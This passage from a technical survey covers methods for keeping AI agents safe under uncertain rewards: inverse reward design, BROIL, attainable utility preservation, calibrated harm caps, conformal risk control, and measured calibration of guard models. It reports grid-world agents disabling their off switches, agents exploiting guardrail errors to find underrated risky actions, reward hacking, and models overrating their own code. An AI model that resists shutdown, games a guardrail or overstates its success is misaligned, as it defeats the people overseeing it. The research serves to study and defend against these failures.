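Inverse reward design reduced the number of runs that entered lava, even when the robot had no indicator for lava. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. However, the researchers picked their planning method after a preliminary comparison on the two easier tasks. They also generated the proxies themselves, so the experiment doesn't test the assumption about how human designers make mistakes.

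The robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, an example given by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They expect the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. The method also needs a prior that gives weight to a close approximation of the true reward. If the robot described terrain only by its colour values, a linear reward probably couldn't represent what people want.

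The posterior makes a robot cautious only if the planner is averse to risk. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines proxy rewards that a designer wrote separately for different environments, then maximizes expected reward. This is equivalent to planning with the posterior's mean reward function, so it would send the delivery robot across the unfamiliar ground.

### Why worst cases need a common baseline

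Adding the same constant to one reward function's value for every option doesn't change how that function ranks the options. But it can change a worst-case decision, because taking the minimum compares rewards from different functions. The table shows this for the delivery robot.

| Adjustment | Short route (R1, R2) | Dirt path (R1, R2) | Worst case, short | Worst case, dirt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
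| None | 10, −20 | 6, 6 | −20 | 6 | Dirt |
| Subtract 40 from R1 | −30, −20 | −34, 6 | −30 | −34 | Short |
| Set the dirt path to 0 | 4, −26 | 0, 0 | −26 | 0 | Dirt |
| Set the short route to 0 | 0, 0 | −4, 26 | 0 | −4 | Short |

The short route's average advantage is 1 in every row, so a robot that maximizes the average always takes it. A robot that maximizes the worst case changes its choice between rows, even though each reward function ranks the two routes the same way throughout. With two options, it picks the one whose reward is set to zero unless the other is better under every reward function.

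Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines. The first sets the value of the starting position to zero under every reward function, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. The second sets the value of the average features from training to zero, so the robot tends to behave as it would have in training. The third compares each route with all the other routes available. The training baseline worked best in their preliminary tests, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps. Choosing a baseline requires a judgment about what is safe, since staying still would be a bad default for a robot on a railway line, for example.

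The planner can take the minimum once for the whole route or separately at each step. Taking it at each step is more pessimistic, because a different reward function can be the worst each time, but it worked much better in the preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because the robot has only a sample of reward functions. For example, suppose each sampled function gives a low reward to each of five unfamiliar terrains with probability 1/2, independently. The chance that a function gives a low reward to all five is 1 in 32, so the probability that a sample of 20 contains no such function is 0.53. But for each individual terrain, the sample almost certainly contains a function that gives it a low reward.

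### Trading average return against the worst objectives

Worst-case planning can make a robot useless. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, maximizes a mixture:

m × E[ψ] + (1 − m) × CVaR[ψ].

Here ψ is a policy's performance under a reward function, m is a number people choose between 0 and 1, and CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average performance over the worst share of the posterior.

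The delivery robot's performance under the worst 10 percent is −20 on the short route and 6 on the dirt path. The robot therefore takes the short route only if 7m − 20(1 − m) > 6, which requires m > 0.963.

Brown and colleagues write the problem as a linear program over the frequencies u(s, a) and report solving problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous problems in which the agent doesn't know how its actions affect the environment.

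In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts. Neglecting an old machine had a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one. The policy never replaced parts with m = 1. With m = 0 and CVaR calculated over the worst 1 percent of 2,000 sampled reward functions, it sometimes replaced them in the second and third stages of ageing and always in the fourth.

A second test shows that the baseline also matters for BROIL. A demonstrator walked across white cells and avoided red ones, which left the penalty for red cells uncertain. When ψ was the policy's own return and m was 0, the agent took a short cut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the short cut crossed fewer of them. When m was still 0 but ψ was the policy's return minus the demonstrator's, the agent avoided red cells completely. The demonstrator had never entered a red cell,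 so an agent that entered one risked a return far below the demonstrator's.

BROIL had better worst-case returns than two earlier methods, but Brown and colleagues measured these returns over the same kind of posterior that BROIL optimizes. The comparison shows that the optimization works, but not that the posterior is right, and they say that BROIL "does not guarantee safety". Sampling adds another weakness, because if only one reward function in 10,000 correctly scores an outcome as catastrophic, a sample of 2,000 has a 0.82 probability of containing no such function.

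### Worst cases over every correlated reward

The planner can also do without a posterior. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is r when people follow a trusted reference policy. They give all these functions the same mean and standard deviation under that policy, which provides a common baseline and a common scale. If the true reward is one of them, a policy's improvement over the reference policy is at least

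r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

G is the improvement measured by the proxy, in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the policy departs from the reference.

A quantilizer that uses the top fraction q of the reference policy's actions has χ² = 1/q − 1. Suppose r = 0.9 and proxy rewards are normally distributed. Choosing from the top 10 percent gives G = 1.75 and guarantees an improvement of 0.52 standard deviations. Choosing from the top 1 percent raises G to 2.67, but the bound falls to −1.78, so the policy could be much worse than the reference.

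In five environments, the policies of Liu and colleagues had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method that penalized departures from the reference policy. The bound applies only to policies that stay in states the reference policy sometimes visits. In other states, the correlation places no limit on how low the true reward could be.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also finds that stronger optimization can make a proxy less useful. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. If the proxy carries a modest amount, a less capable agent that uses it can still do better than one that ignores it.

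### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, without estimating the true reward. The method relies on the assumption that breaking a vase or damaging a machine interferes with many goals, probably including the unknown correct one.

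For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action a and then pursued that goal. The agent's adjusted reward is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an agent has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner makes one of them impossible, so the penalty is 0.67 × 10/30 = 0.22 when λ = 0.67. Walking around the crate changes each value by 0.1 and costs only 0.007.

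Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full version used a perfect model of the environment to predict events nine steps ahead.

| Agent | What it did wrong |
|---|---|
| Full version | Nothing |
| No model of the environment | Disabled its off switch |
| Penalty for decreases only | Disabled its off switch |
| Comparison with the starting state | Disabled its off switch and blocked a moving pallet |
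| Comparison with never having acted | Put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, where it broke |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Trapped a crate, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch |

The choice of baseline explains several of these failures. The agent stopped a pallet that moves by itself because the movement counted as a change from the starting state. When the baseline was instead what would have happened if the agent had never acted, an intact vase counted as a change, and the agent could end the penalty by letting the vase break after collecting its reward. The full version avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

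The agent without a model failed because it looked only one step ahead. If staying switched on is worth 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the off switch now is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty therefore reflects a difference of 1, although the real alternative is being switched off and losing all 250.

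As few as five random goals made the agent careful, which supports the idea that the ability to pursue one goal usually correlates with the ability to pursue others. Real environments have far more possible states, so learning the values of random goals there would take too much data. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) instead uses a single auxiliary goal, learned from random exploration. It tests this approach in a game with randomly generated levels, where side effects spread over time.

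### What the penalty leaves unprotected

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options rather than other people's. An agent that leaks poison into a river incurs no penalty if it can still pursue all its auxiliary goals. The paper instead sets a limit on harm to the people affected and lets the agent pursue its own objective within that limit. Turner and colleagues raised a related concern in 2022, that an agent trying to keep its options open might prevent people from correcting it.

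The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe. If a reactor vessel will rupture unless the controller opens a relief valve, opening it preserves many goals that would otherwise become impossible, but the formula penalizes this as heavily as an equally large loss. The penalty strength λ is hard to set. In the grid worlds, reaching the target ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task.

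*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks an agent's objectives rather than trading them off directly. A version of attainable utility preservation ranks above the task reward but below deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible and telling the truth.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the trade-off but adjust λ as the agent acts. They replace the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and penalize actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default. After each action, they observe a loss between 0 and 1 and update

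new λ = λ + η × (loss − target).

With a target of 0.05 and a step size η of 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one loss. The average loss after n actions is at most

target + ((Λ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and Λ is a value high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If Λ = 2 and λ₀ = 0, the bound after 1,000 actions is 0.071.

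This bound applies to actual losses and doesn't depend on anyone's credences, even if an adversary picks the situations. But it requires that the default never cause a loss and that the overseers score every other action differently from the default. If they all give a harmful action the same score as the default, no value of λ will block it. The agent also becomes more cautious only after a loss. A target of 0.05 allows about 50 losses in 1,000 actions, and the first could be a rupture. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

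## What calibration guarantees and how it fails

A harm cap has to work before the first loss, unlike Overman and Bayati's method, so it depends on probabilities stated in advance. If those probabilities are calibrated, capping the stated risk also limits how often harm occurs.

### From a cap to a frequency

Let p be the stated probability of harm for a proposed action, and let the guardrail allow the action if p ≤ C. Under calibration, a fraction v of the actions with p = v do harm. Summing over the values of v up to C,

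P(H and p ≤ C) = Σ P(p = v) × v ≤ C × P(p ≤ C).

Dividing by P(p ≤ C) gives P(H | allowed) ≤ C. The proof fails only if the stated probabilities are too low.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, and the guardrail assigns a harm probability of 0.001 to 6,000 of them, 0.008 to 3,000 and 0.05 to 1,000. With a threshold of C = 0.01, it allows the first 9,000 and blocks the rest. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 6 + 24 = 30 of the allowed actions will do harm, or 0.33 percent. About 50 of the blocked actions would have done harm.

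Another guardrail could give every action the same probability of harm, 0.008. It would also be perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 10,000 actions would do harm, but it would allow every action, and all 80 harms would occur. The harm rate would still be below the cap, as the proof requires. Dawid made the same point about a weather forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes it about language models. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, yet its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

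Calibration therefore limits the average risk over a class of actions but not the risk of any single action, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 reactor plants.

### How overconfidence scales

Overconfident forecasters state probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. In a simple model, the true log-odds are some fraction of the stated log-odds. If the fraction is one half, the true odds are the square root of the stated odds. A stated probability of 0.001 means odds of 1 to 999, whose square root is 1 to 31.6, so the true probability is about 0.031.

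| Stated probability of harm | True probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 9.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.031 | 31 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |

The same degree of overconfidence distorts small probabilities much more than middling ones. To keep the true probability of harm at or below 0.01, people would have to cap the estimated probability at about 0.0001. The overconfident agent in the off-switch example similarly did harm about 5,000 times as often as it predicted.

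People who know the fraction can undo the error by multiplying the stated log-odds by it. Temperature scaling estimates this correction from data, and Platt scaling also adds a constant. Both usually rely on data with few very small probabilities, or few harms at those probabilities, so the correction in the tail is largely an extrapolation. Weather forecasting offers some evidence that calibration can differ in the tail. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) finds that state-of-the-art models of British wind speeds are not calibrated for extreme winds. Changing the training objective improved forecasts of extreme winds but made forecasts of common wind speeds less well calibrated.

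### Why choosing among actions can break the guarantee

The guarantee holds for any filter that depends only on the stated probability, because the proof applies to each value of p separately. The guarantee can fail when an agent also uses information correlated with the guardrail's errors.

Suppose the guardrail gives each of 10,000 reactor recipes a harm probability of 0.01. For 9,900 of them the true probability is 0.001, and for the other 100 it is 0.901. Running every recipe once would cause an average of 9.9 + 90.1 = 100 ruptures, which is 1 percent of the recipes, so the guardrail is calibrated. But if the dangerous recipes also have the highest yields, an agent that searches the whole list for yield will pick one of them, even if it knows nothing about the guardrail. The guardrail still gives that recipe a harm probability of 0.01, but the vessel ruptures about 90 percent of the time.

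A weaker search raises the rupture rate less. If the agent draws ten recipes at random and runs the one with the highest yield, it finds a dangerous one about 9.6 percent of the time, and the rupture rate is 8.7 percent. In general, choosing the best of N random draws can raise the rate to at most N times the stated probability, by the same argument that bounds the harm from a quantilizer.

Noise in the estimates can cause a similar error even when the agent considers only those estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that a decision-maker who chooses the option with the highest estimated value, without adjusting the estimates, should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example. Three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed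 error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54.

Ben-Haim also gives a short proof. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

estimate(i) − true(i) ≥ estimate(i) − true(j) ≥ estimate(j) − true(j).

The first step holds because j has the highest true value, and the second because i has the highest estimate. The last term is zero on average, so the average disappointment can't be negative.

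The optimizer's curse is smaller when the options' true values differ. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, Smith and Winkler (2006) reported an expected disappointment of 0.22, which they corrected to 0.54 in 2007 after a reader questioned the simulation. Shared errors also matter less, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't change which option ranks first.

Choosing the action that looks safest is dangerous because its probability of harm tends to be underestimated. Suppose ten recipes all have a true harm probability of 0.01, and the errors in the controller's log-odds estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be 1.54 too low on average, which corresponds to an estimated probability of about 0.002.

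The estimates here are unbiased but not calibrated, so this doesn't contradict the claim that choosing by the stated probability is harmless. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, while a calibrated one is right on average for a given *stated* value. In this example, the recipes with a stated probability of 0.002 do harm 1 percent of the time.

Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with a posterior average that combines it with a prior. If true values and errors have the same spread, for example, the decision-maker should move each estimate halfway back to the prior mean. Once he has conditioned on all the estimates, each posterior average is correct by his own credences, including the one for the option those estimates lead him to choose. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. He instead picks the option that could tolerate the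 largest error, relative to its typical error, and still meet a requirement. If the requirement is a harm probability of at most 0.01, a recipe estimated at 0.002 with a typical error of 0.004 can tolerate an error twice the typical size. A recipe estimated at 0.004 with a typical error of 0.001 can tolerate one six times the typical size, so it ranks higher. This method doesn't need a prior, but it still requires the size of a typical error.

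### Calibration within groups and for decisions

*Multicalibration* requires a forecaster to be calibrated overall and within every group on a list. If the list includes the top 1 percent of recipes by yield, the guardrail can no longer give the 100 dangerous recipes a probability of 0.01, because 90 percent of those 100 cause a rupture.

*Decision calibration* instead requires that, for each decision rule on a given list, the average loss calculated from the stated probabilities equals the actual average loss when that rule picks the actions. This can be much easier to achieve because errors that don't affect any of the decisions don't matter.

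Both are partial remedies, since the list has to include the group the agent will end up choosing from or the rule it will use to choose. Retraining the agent can change both the group and the rule. Checking rare groups also takes many samples. If 1 percent of recipes belong to a group, a tester who draws recipes at random needs about 30,000 of them to get 300 from that group.

### Why a coherent agent expects to be calibrated

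Dawid's theorem concerns a more demanding form of calibration, which covers every group that someone could pick out before the outcome. Each day a forecaster states the probability of some event, such as rain tomorrow, and then learns whether it happened. Someone selects days for a test, using any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knew when he made the forecast. Let f be the fraction of selected days on which the event happened, and let m be the average probability he stated for those days. If the test never runs out of days, then with probability 1 according to the forecaster's own credences,

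f − m → 0.

In the proof, the error on each selected day is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. The forecaster expects this error to be zero, given everything he knew beforehand. The errors therefore behave like the winnings from a series of fair bets of limited size, and their average tends to zero.

The theorem requires only that the forecaster's probabilities be coherent, that is, that they obey the laws of probability. Suppose he states a median for tomorrow's maximum temperature every day, and on 80 of 100 days the temperature is above his median. By his own credences, these were 100 independent events with probability 1/2, and the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. He must still give probability 1/2 to the temperature being above his next median. If he instead shifts his forecasts to match the record, he is incoherent, because he already knew the record to date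 when he made each forecast.

The same applies to an agent that computes exact posteriors. If asked how often its allowed actions will do harm, it must give a figure no higher than its cap. This follows only from the consistency of its beliefs and isn't evidence about the world. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, Kadane describes a person who is coherent but certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one.

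Dawid found the result troubling because coherence requires forecasters to give probability zero to being miscalibrated, even though real forecasters often are and no sensible one would rule it out. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities like those from a statistical system, which people use while it seems to work and replace when it doesn't. This is reasonable advice for weather forecasts, but when the harm is irreversible, forecasters may see no clear sign of miscalibration until the catastrophe happens.

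Kadane thought the theorem much less damaging. It covers only an infinite future in which the forecaster expects to learn everything that can be learned, and no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. It also requires the forecaster to have decided in advance how to respond to every possible discovery, which no person can do. Lad (1984), in *The calibration question*, argued that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. He proposed defining calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and showed that every coherent body of opinion is then well calibrated. This definition resolves Dawid's paradox, but people who want to know how often vessels will rupture still need the frequencies.

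Dawid also describes a case in which the forecaster is right to expect calibration. If the data come from a distribution in the forecaster's model, the prior doesn't exclude that distribution, and the data can identify it, then the forecasts approach the true probabilities and become calibrated. This result doesn't show how soon that happens, and it doesn't cover an agent whose theories all exclude the true distribution.

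A simple calibration check can miss that a forecaster has ignored relevant information. Suppose it rains on 80 percent of days that follow a wet day and on 20 percent of days that follow a dry one. A forecaster who treats days as independent will eventually forecast about a 50 percent chance of rain every day. He appears calibrated because it rains on half of all days. A check limited to days that follow a wet day would reveal the error, since it rains on 80 percent of them.

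### Oakes's counterexample

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent forecaster could adapt so well to his own record that he would be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that it is impossible. He lets the true probability of rain depend on the forecast x:

true probability = x + 1/2 if x ≤ 1/2, and 1 − x if x > 1/2.

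For any coherent forecasting method, there is a possible world in which the true probability never equals the forecast and the forecaster is miscalibrated. In one such world, it rains 80 percent of the time when he states 0.3 and 50.1 percent of the time when he states 0.001.

A forecaster can avoid the construction by choosing his forecasts partly at random. Some randomized procedures are calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes, as long as no outcome depends on the random draw used to forecast it. Their forecasts can still be uninformative, and long-run calibration doesn't protect against a harm that happens once.

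Another answer is that the counterexample is unrealistic, because rain doesn't depend on forecasts. This is persuasive for weather, but less so for a guardrail whose estimates affect what an agent does. An agent that gets more reward from risky actions, and learns which ones the guardrail allows, will tend to find actions whose estimated probability of harm is low but whose true probability is high.

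### What a clean record can show

If coherence provides no evidence of calibration, people have to check calibration by comparing the stated probabilities with outcomes. This takes a lot of data when harms are rare. If the true rate of harm is r, the probability of no harm in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A record of n trials without harm therefore gives a 95 percent upper limit on r of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

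Supporting an upper limit of 0.01 on the probability of harm takes about 300 trials without harm, and a limit of 10⁻⁶ takes about three million. One harm in n trials raises the upper limit to about 4.7/n. Twenty-five hot batches without a rupture rule out only rupture rates above about 11 percent, and if all the batches were run in one vessel, they may provide little evidence about the next vessel.

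Severe overconfidence is easier to detect than a low rate of harm is to confirm. If actions with a stated harm probability of 0.001 actually have a probability of 0.031, a series of 97 such actions has a 95 percent chance of including at least one harm. Confirming that the rate is no higher than 0.001 takes about 3,000 actions. For either test, the actions have to resemble the ones the agent will take later, and the testers have to be able to survive a failure.

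The probability of some rare events is easier to estimate for language models, because people can run a model many times and compute the probability of each output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates rates of harmful output of around 10⁻⁴ with only 500 samples. It draws the samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weights each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For instance, if 100 of 500 samples are harmful and their average weight is 0.0005, the estimated rate is 0.0001. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by splitting a rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplying their conditional probabilities. Both methods estimate how often a model produces some output, but not how often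 that output leads to harm.

### Conformal risk control

People can also use past cases to set the guardrail's threshold directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, do this without assuming that the model's probabilities are calibrated, or even that they are probabilities. Let λ measure the guardrail's strictness, and let a case have a loss of 1 if the guardrail allows the action and harm follows, and 0 otherwise. A stricter guardrail can only lower this loss. Given n past cases with known outcomes, a maximum loss of B and a target t, the method picks the smallest λ for which

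(n/(n + 1)) × (average loss in the n cases) + B/(n + 1) ≤ t.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most t.

The proof starts by adding the next case to the other n, as if its loss were already known. If the n + 1 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is their average loss. A threshold that keeps this average below t would therefore keep the expected loss below t. The next case's loss isn't known yet, so the formula uses the largest possible loss, B, in its place. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

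With B = 1, the second term alone is 1/(n + 1), so a target of 0.001 requires at least 999 cases, even if none of them involved harm. With fewer cases, the method defaults to the strictest setting, which for a guardrail means blocking everything. With 9,999 cases, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions among them.

The minimum of 999 is lower than the 3,000 trials the rule of three requires because the guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over possible sets of past cases as well as over the next case. An unlucky set of past cases can therefore produce a threshold whose true risk is above the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss at most 10 percent of each polyp's area on average. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 1,000 images to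 set the threshold and 781 to check it. The average share missed was 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so if the results were roughly normal, about 45 percent of the splits exceeded the target.

Like the bound for acting on a set of causal graphs, this bound doesn't limit the harm rate among the actions that go ahead. People might prefer to limit that rate, but it can rise as the guardrail becomes stricter, for example if the guardrail removes safe actions first. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when strictness can raise the loss, the expected loss under their method can come arbitrarily close to B.

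Two papers from 2026 relax this condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* shows that the guarantee mainly needs stability, meaning that adding or removing one case has little effect on the chosen threshold. Prinster and colleagues rely on a similar idea in their method for limiting a new policy. They also applied the method to answers to medical questions, where it controlled the share of false claims among those the system kept and retained more true claims than existing methods.

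Exchangeability is harder to do without. It fails if the vessel ages or the agent learns which actions the guardrail allows. The method also requires data on what would have happened after each action that a looser threshold would have allowed, including the catastrophic ones. For reactor ruptures, most of those outcomes would have to come from simulations.

### Measured calibration of guard models

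Companies already use language models as guardrails, mostly to classify text as harmful or harmless. The usual measure of their calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, testers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several guard models and found the lowest average error, 0.0875, for its own model, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested versions of Llama Guard 3 that its training method had made less sensitive to rewording. Their errors on the BeaverTails benchmark were still between 0.23 and 0.29.

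*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports the best result, a guard with an error of 0.043, or 0.015 after temperature scaling. The paper also tested a guard that reasons in words before giving a verdict. That guard placed 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one, which left almost no room to adjust a threshold. When limited to blocking 1 percent of harmless content, it kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

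These errors tend to grow on unfamiliar data. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guardrail's decision was correct, and tested them on 13 unseen datasets. The best combination had an average error of 0.206.

Even a calibration error of 0.015 offers little assurance about a harm cap of 0.01. If a guard assigns every action a harm probability of 0.001 and the actual rate of harm is 0.016, its calibration error is 0.015, but it has underestimated the risk by a factor of 16. Using ten equal-width bins, as is common, makes this worse because probabilities of 0.001 and 0.09 fall in the same bin, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

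### Measured calibration of stated confidence

An agent can also report how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requesting a confidence with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day. The answers were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25 percent scores 0.1875.

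Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting honest confidence in their guesses. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was newer than several of the others. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question, which is safer than overconfidence for an agent that has to decide when to ask for help. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and 200 questions are far too few to test very small probabilities.

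Models do worse when they predict real events. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that the models were systematically overconfident and that most did worse than a forecaster who always states the base rate.

Overconfidence is also severe when models judge their own work on long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success, either before the work or after reading the finished code. The last two columns show how often the estimate was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

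| Model | Predicted success, after | Actual success | Ranking, before | Ranking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the code than after, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

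For GPT-5.2-Codex, Platt scaling reduced the error much further, to 0.01. Temperature scaling alone could not have done this, because it cannot move a probability across 50 percent, and the model's average prediction was on the wrong side. Neither method changes the order of the predictions, so after scaling, the model's estimates are right on average but still barely distinguish good code from bad, like the guardrail that gives every action the same probability.

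Agreement between models was also a poor sign of accuracy. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct.

Some of the error comes from how models report confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 in the confidence that four models stated in words, and 0.03 to 0.11 in a calibrated measure based on the probabilities of their answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, which is almost unrelated to the signal that determines their stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the accuracy signal reduced the calibration error by a factor of four to seven.

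## When the true theory is not among those considered

Many of the bounds so far assume *realizability*, meaning that the true theory is among those the agent considers and has a prior above zero. Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't show whether the agent has ever considered the true theory. No theory on an agent's list describes every weld and seal in a reactor exactly, so the assumption is rarely strictly true. How much this matters depends largely on whether the theories on the list are right about harm.

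### Where the guardrail's proof needs the true theory

The proof for the plausible set requires that W, the inverse of the true theory's posterior, is never expected to rise. This holds only because the true theory generates the data, so the probability q(z) that it gives an observation z is also the probability that z occurs, and the two cancel. If a theory is slightly wrong and z occurs with probability g(z), the expected new value of W for that theory is W × Σ m(z) × g(z)/q(z), where m(z) is the average probability the theories give z, weighted by their posteriors. This can be larger than W, in which case Ville's inequality no longer applies and the theory's posterior may drift to zero.

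The last step of the proof requires only that some theory in the plausible set give harm at least its true probability, since the highest forecast in the set is then high enough. For this step, the theory can be wrong about everything else, but it still has to predict everything else well enough to stay in the set.

### An accurate theory that is wrong about harm

Suppose 70 percent of the reactor's ordinary batches pass a quality test, and the agent considers two theories with equal priors.

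| | Share of batches that pass | Chance that a hot batch ruptures the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Theory A | 0.70 | 0 |
| Theory B | 0.69 | 0.60 |

All the data come from ordinary batches, which never rupture the vessel. Each batch moves the logarithm of the odds towards A by an average of

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.69) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.31) ≈ 0.000235.

After 50,000 batches, 35,000 of which passed, the total is 11.8 and the odds favour A by about 128,000 to 1. The number of passes varies by chance, but B would be ahead less than 1 percent of the time.

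The posterior average probability of a rupture in a hot batch is now about 0.000005. A plausible set with α = 0.0005 drops B after about 32,000 batches, and the highest forecast of harm in the set is then zero. The guardrail would allow the hot batch under any harm cap. A smaller α only delays the error, because the next 50,000 batches multiply the odds against B by 128,000 again.

None of the evidence against B concerns ruptures. Even if B also gave each ordinary batch a rupture risk of 0.00001, a record of 50,000 batches without a rupture would favour A by only a further factor of 1.6. A single rupture would refute A, under which ruptures are impossible, but only after destroying the vessel.

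*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general result that, under regularity conditions, the posterior settles on the available theory with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. More data generally doesn't correct the error. The posterior's spread is also unreliable, so a 95 percent interval need not contain even the closest theory's parameter value 95 percent of the time. Outliers can also strongly affect which theory is closest, because the score that measures closeness has no upper limit on the penalty for giving an observed event a probability near zero. If a faulty gauge produces a reading with probability 0.01 under theory A and 0.000001 under theory B, that one reading favours A by a factor of 10,000.

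Bengio and colleagues remark that their result for independent data can be adapted to cases where the true theory is missing, with the posterior concentrating on the theories closest to it in relative entropy. This does not restore the bound on harm, because the estimate is then eventually at least as high only as the probability of harm under the closest theory, which is zero in the example.

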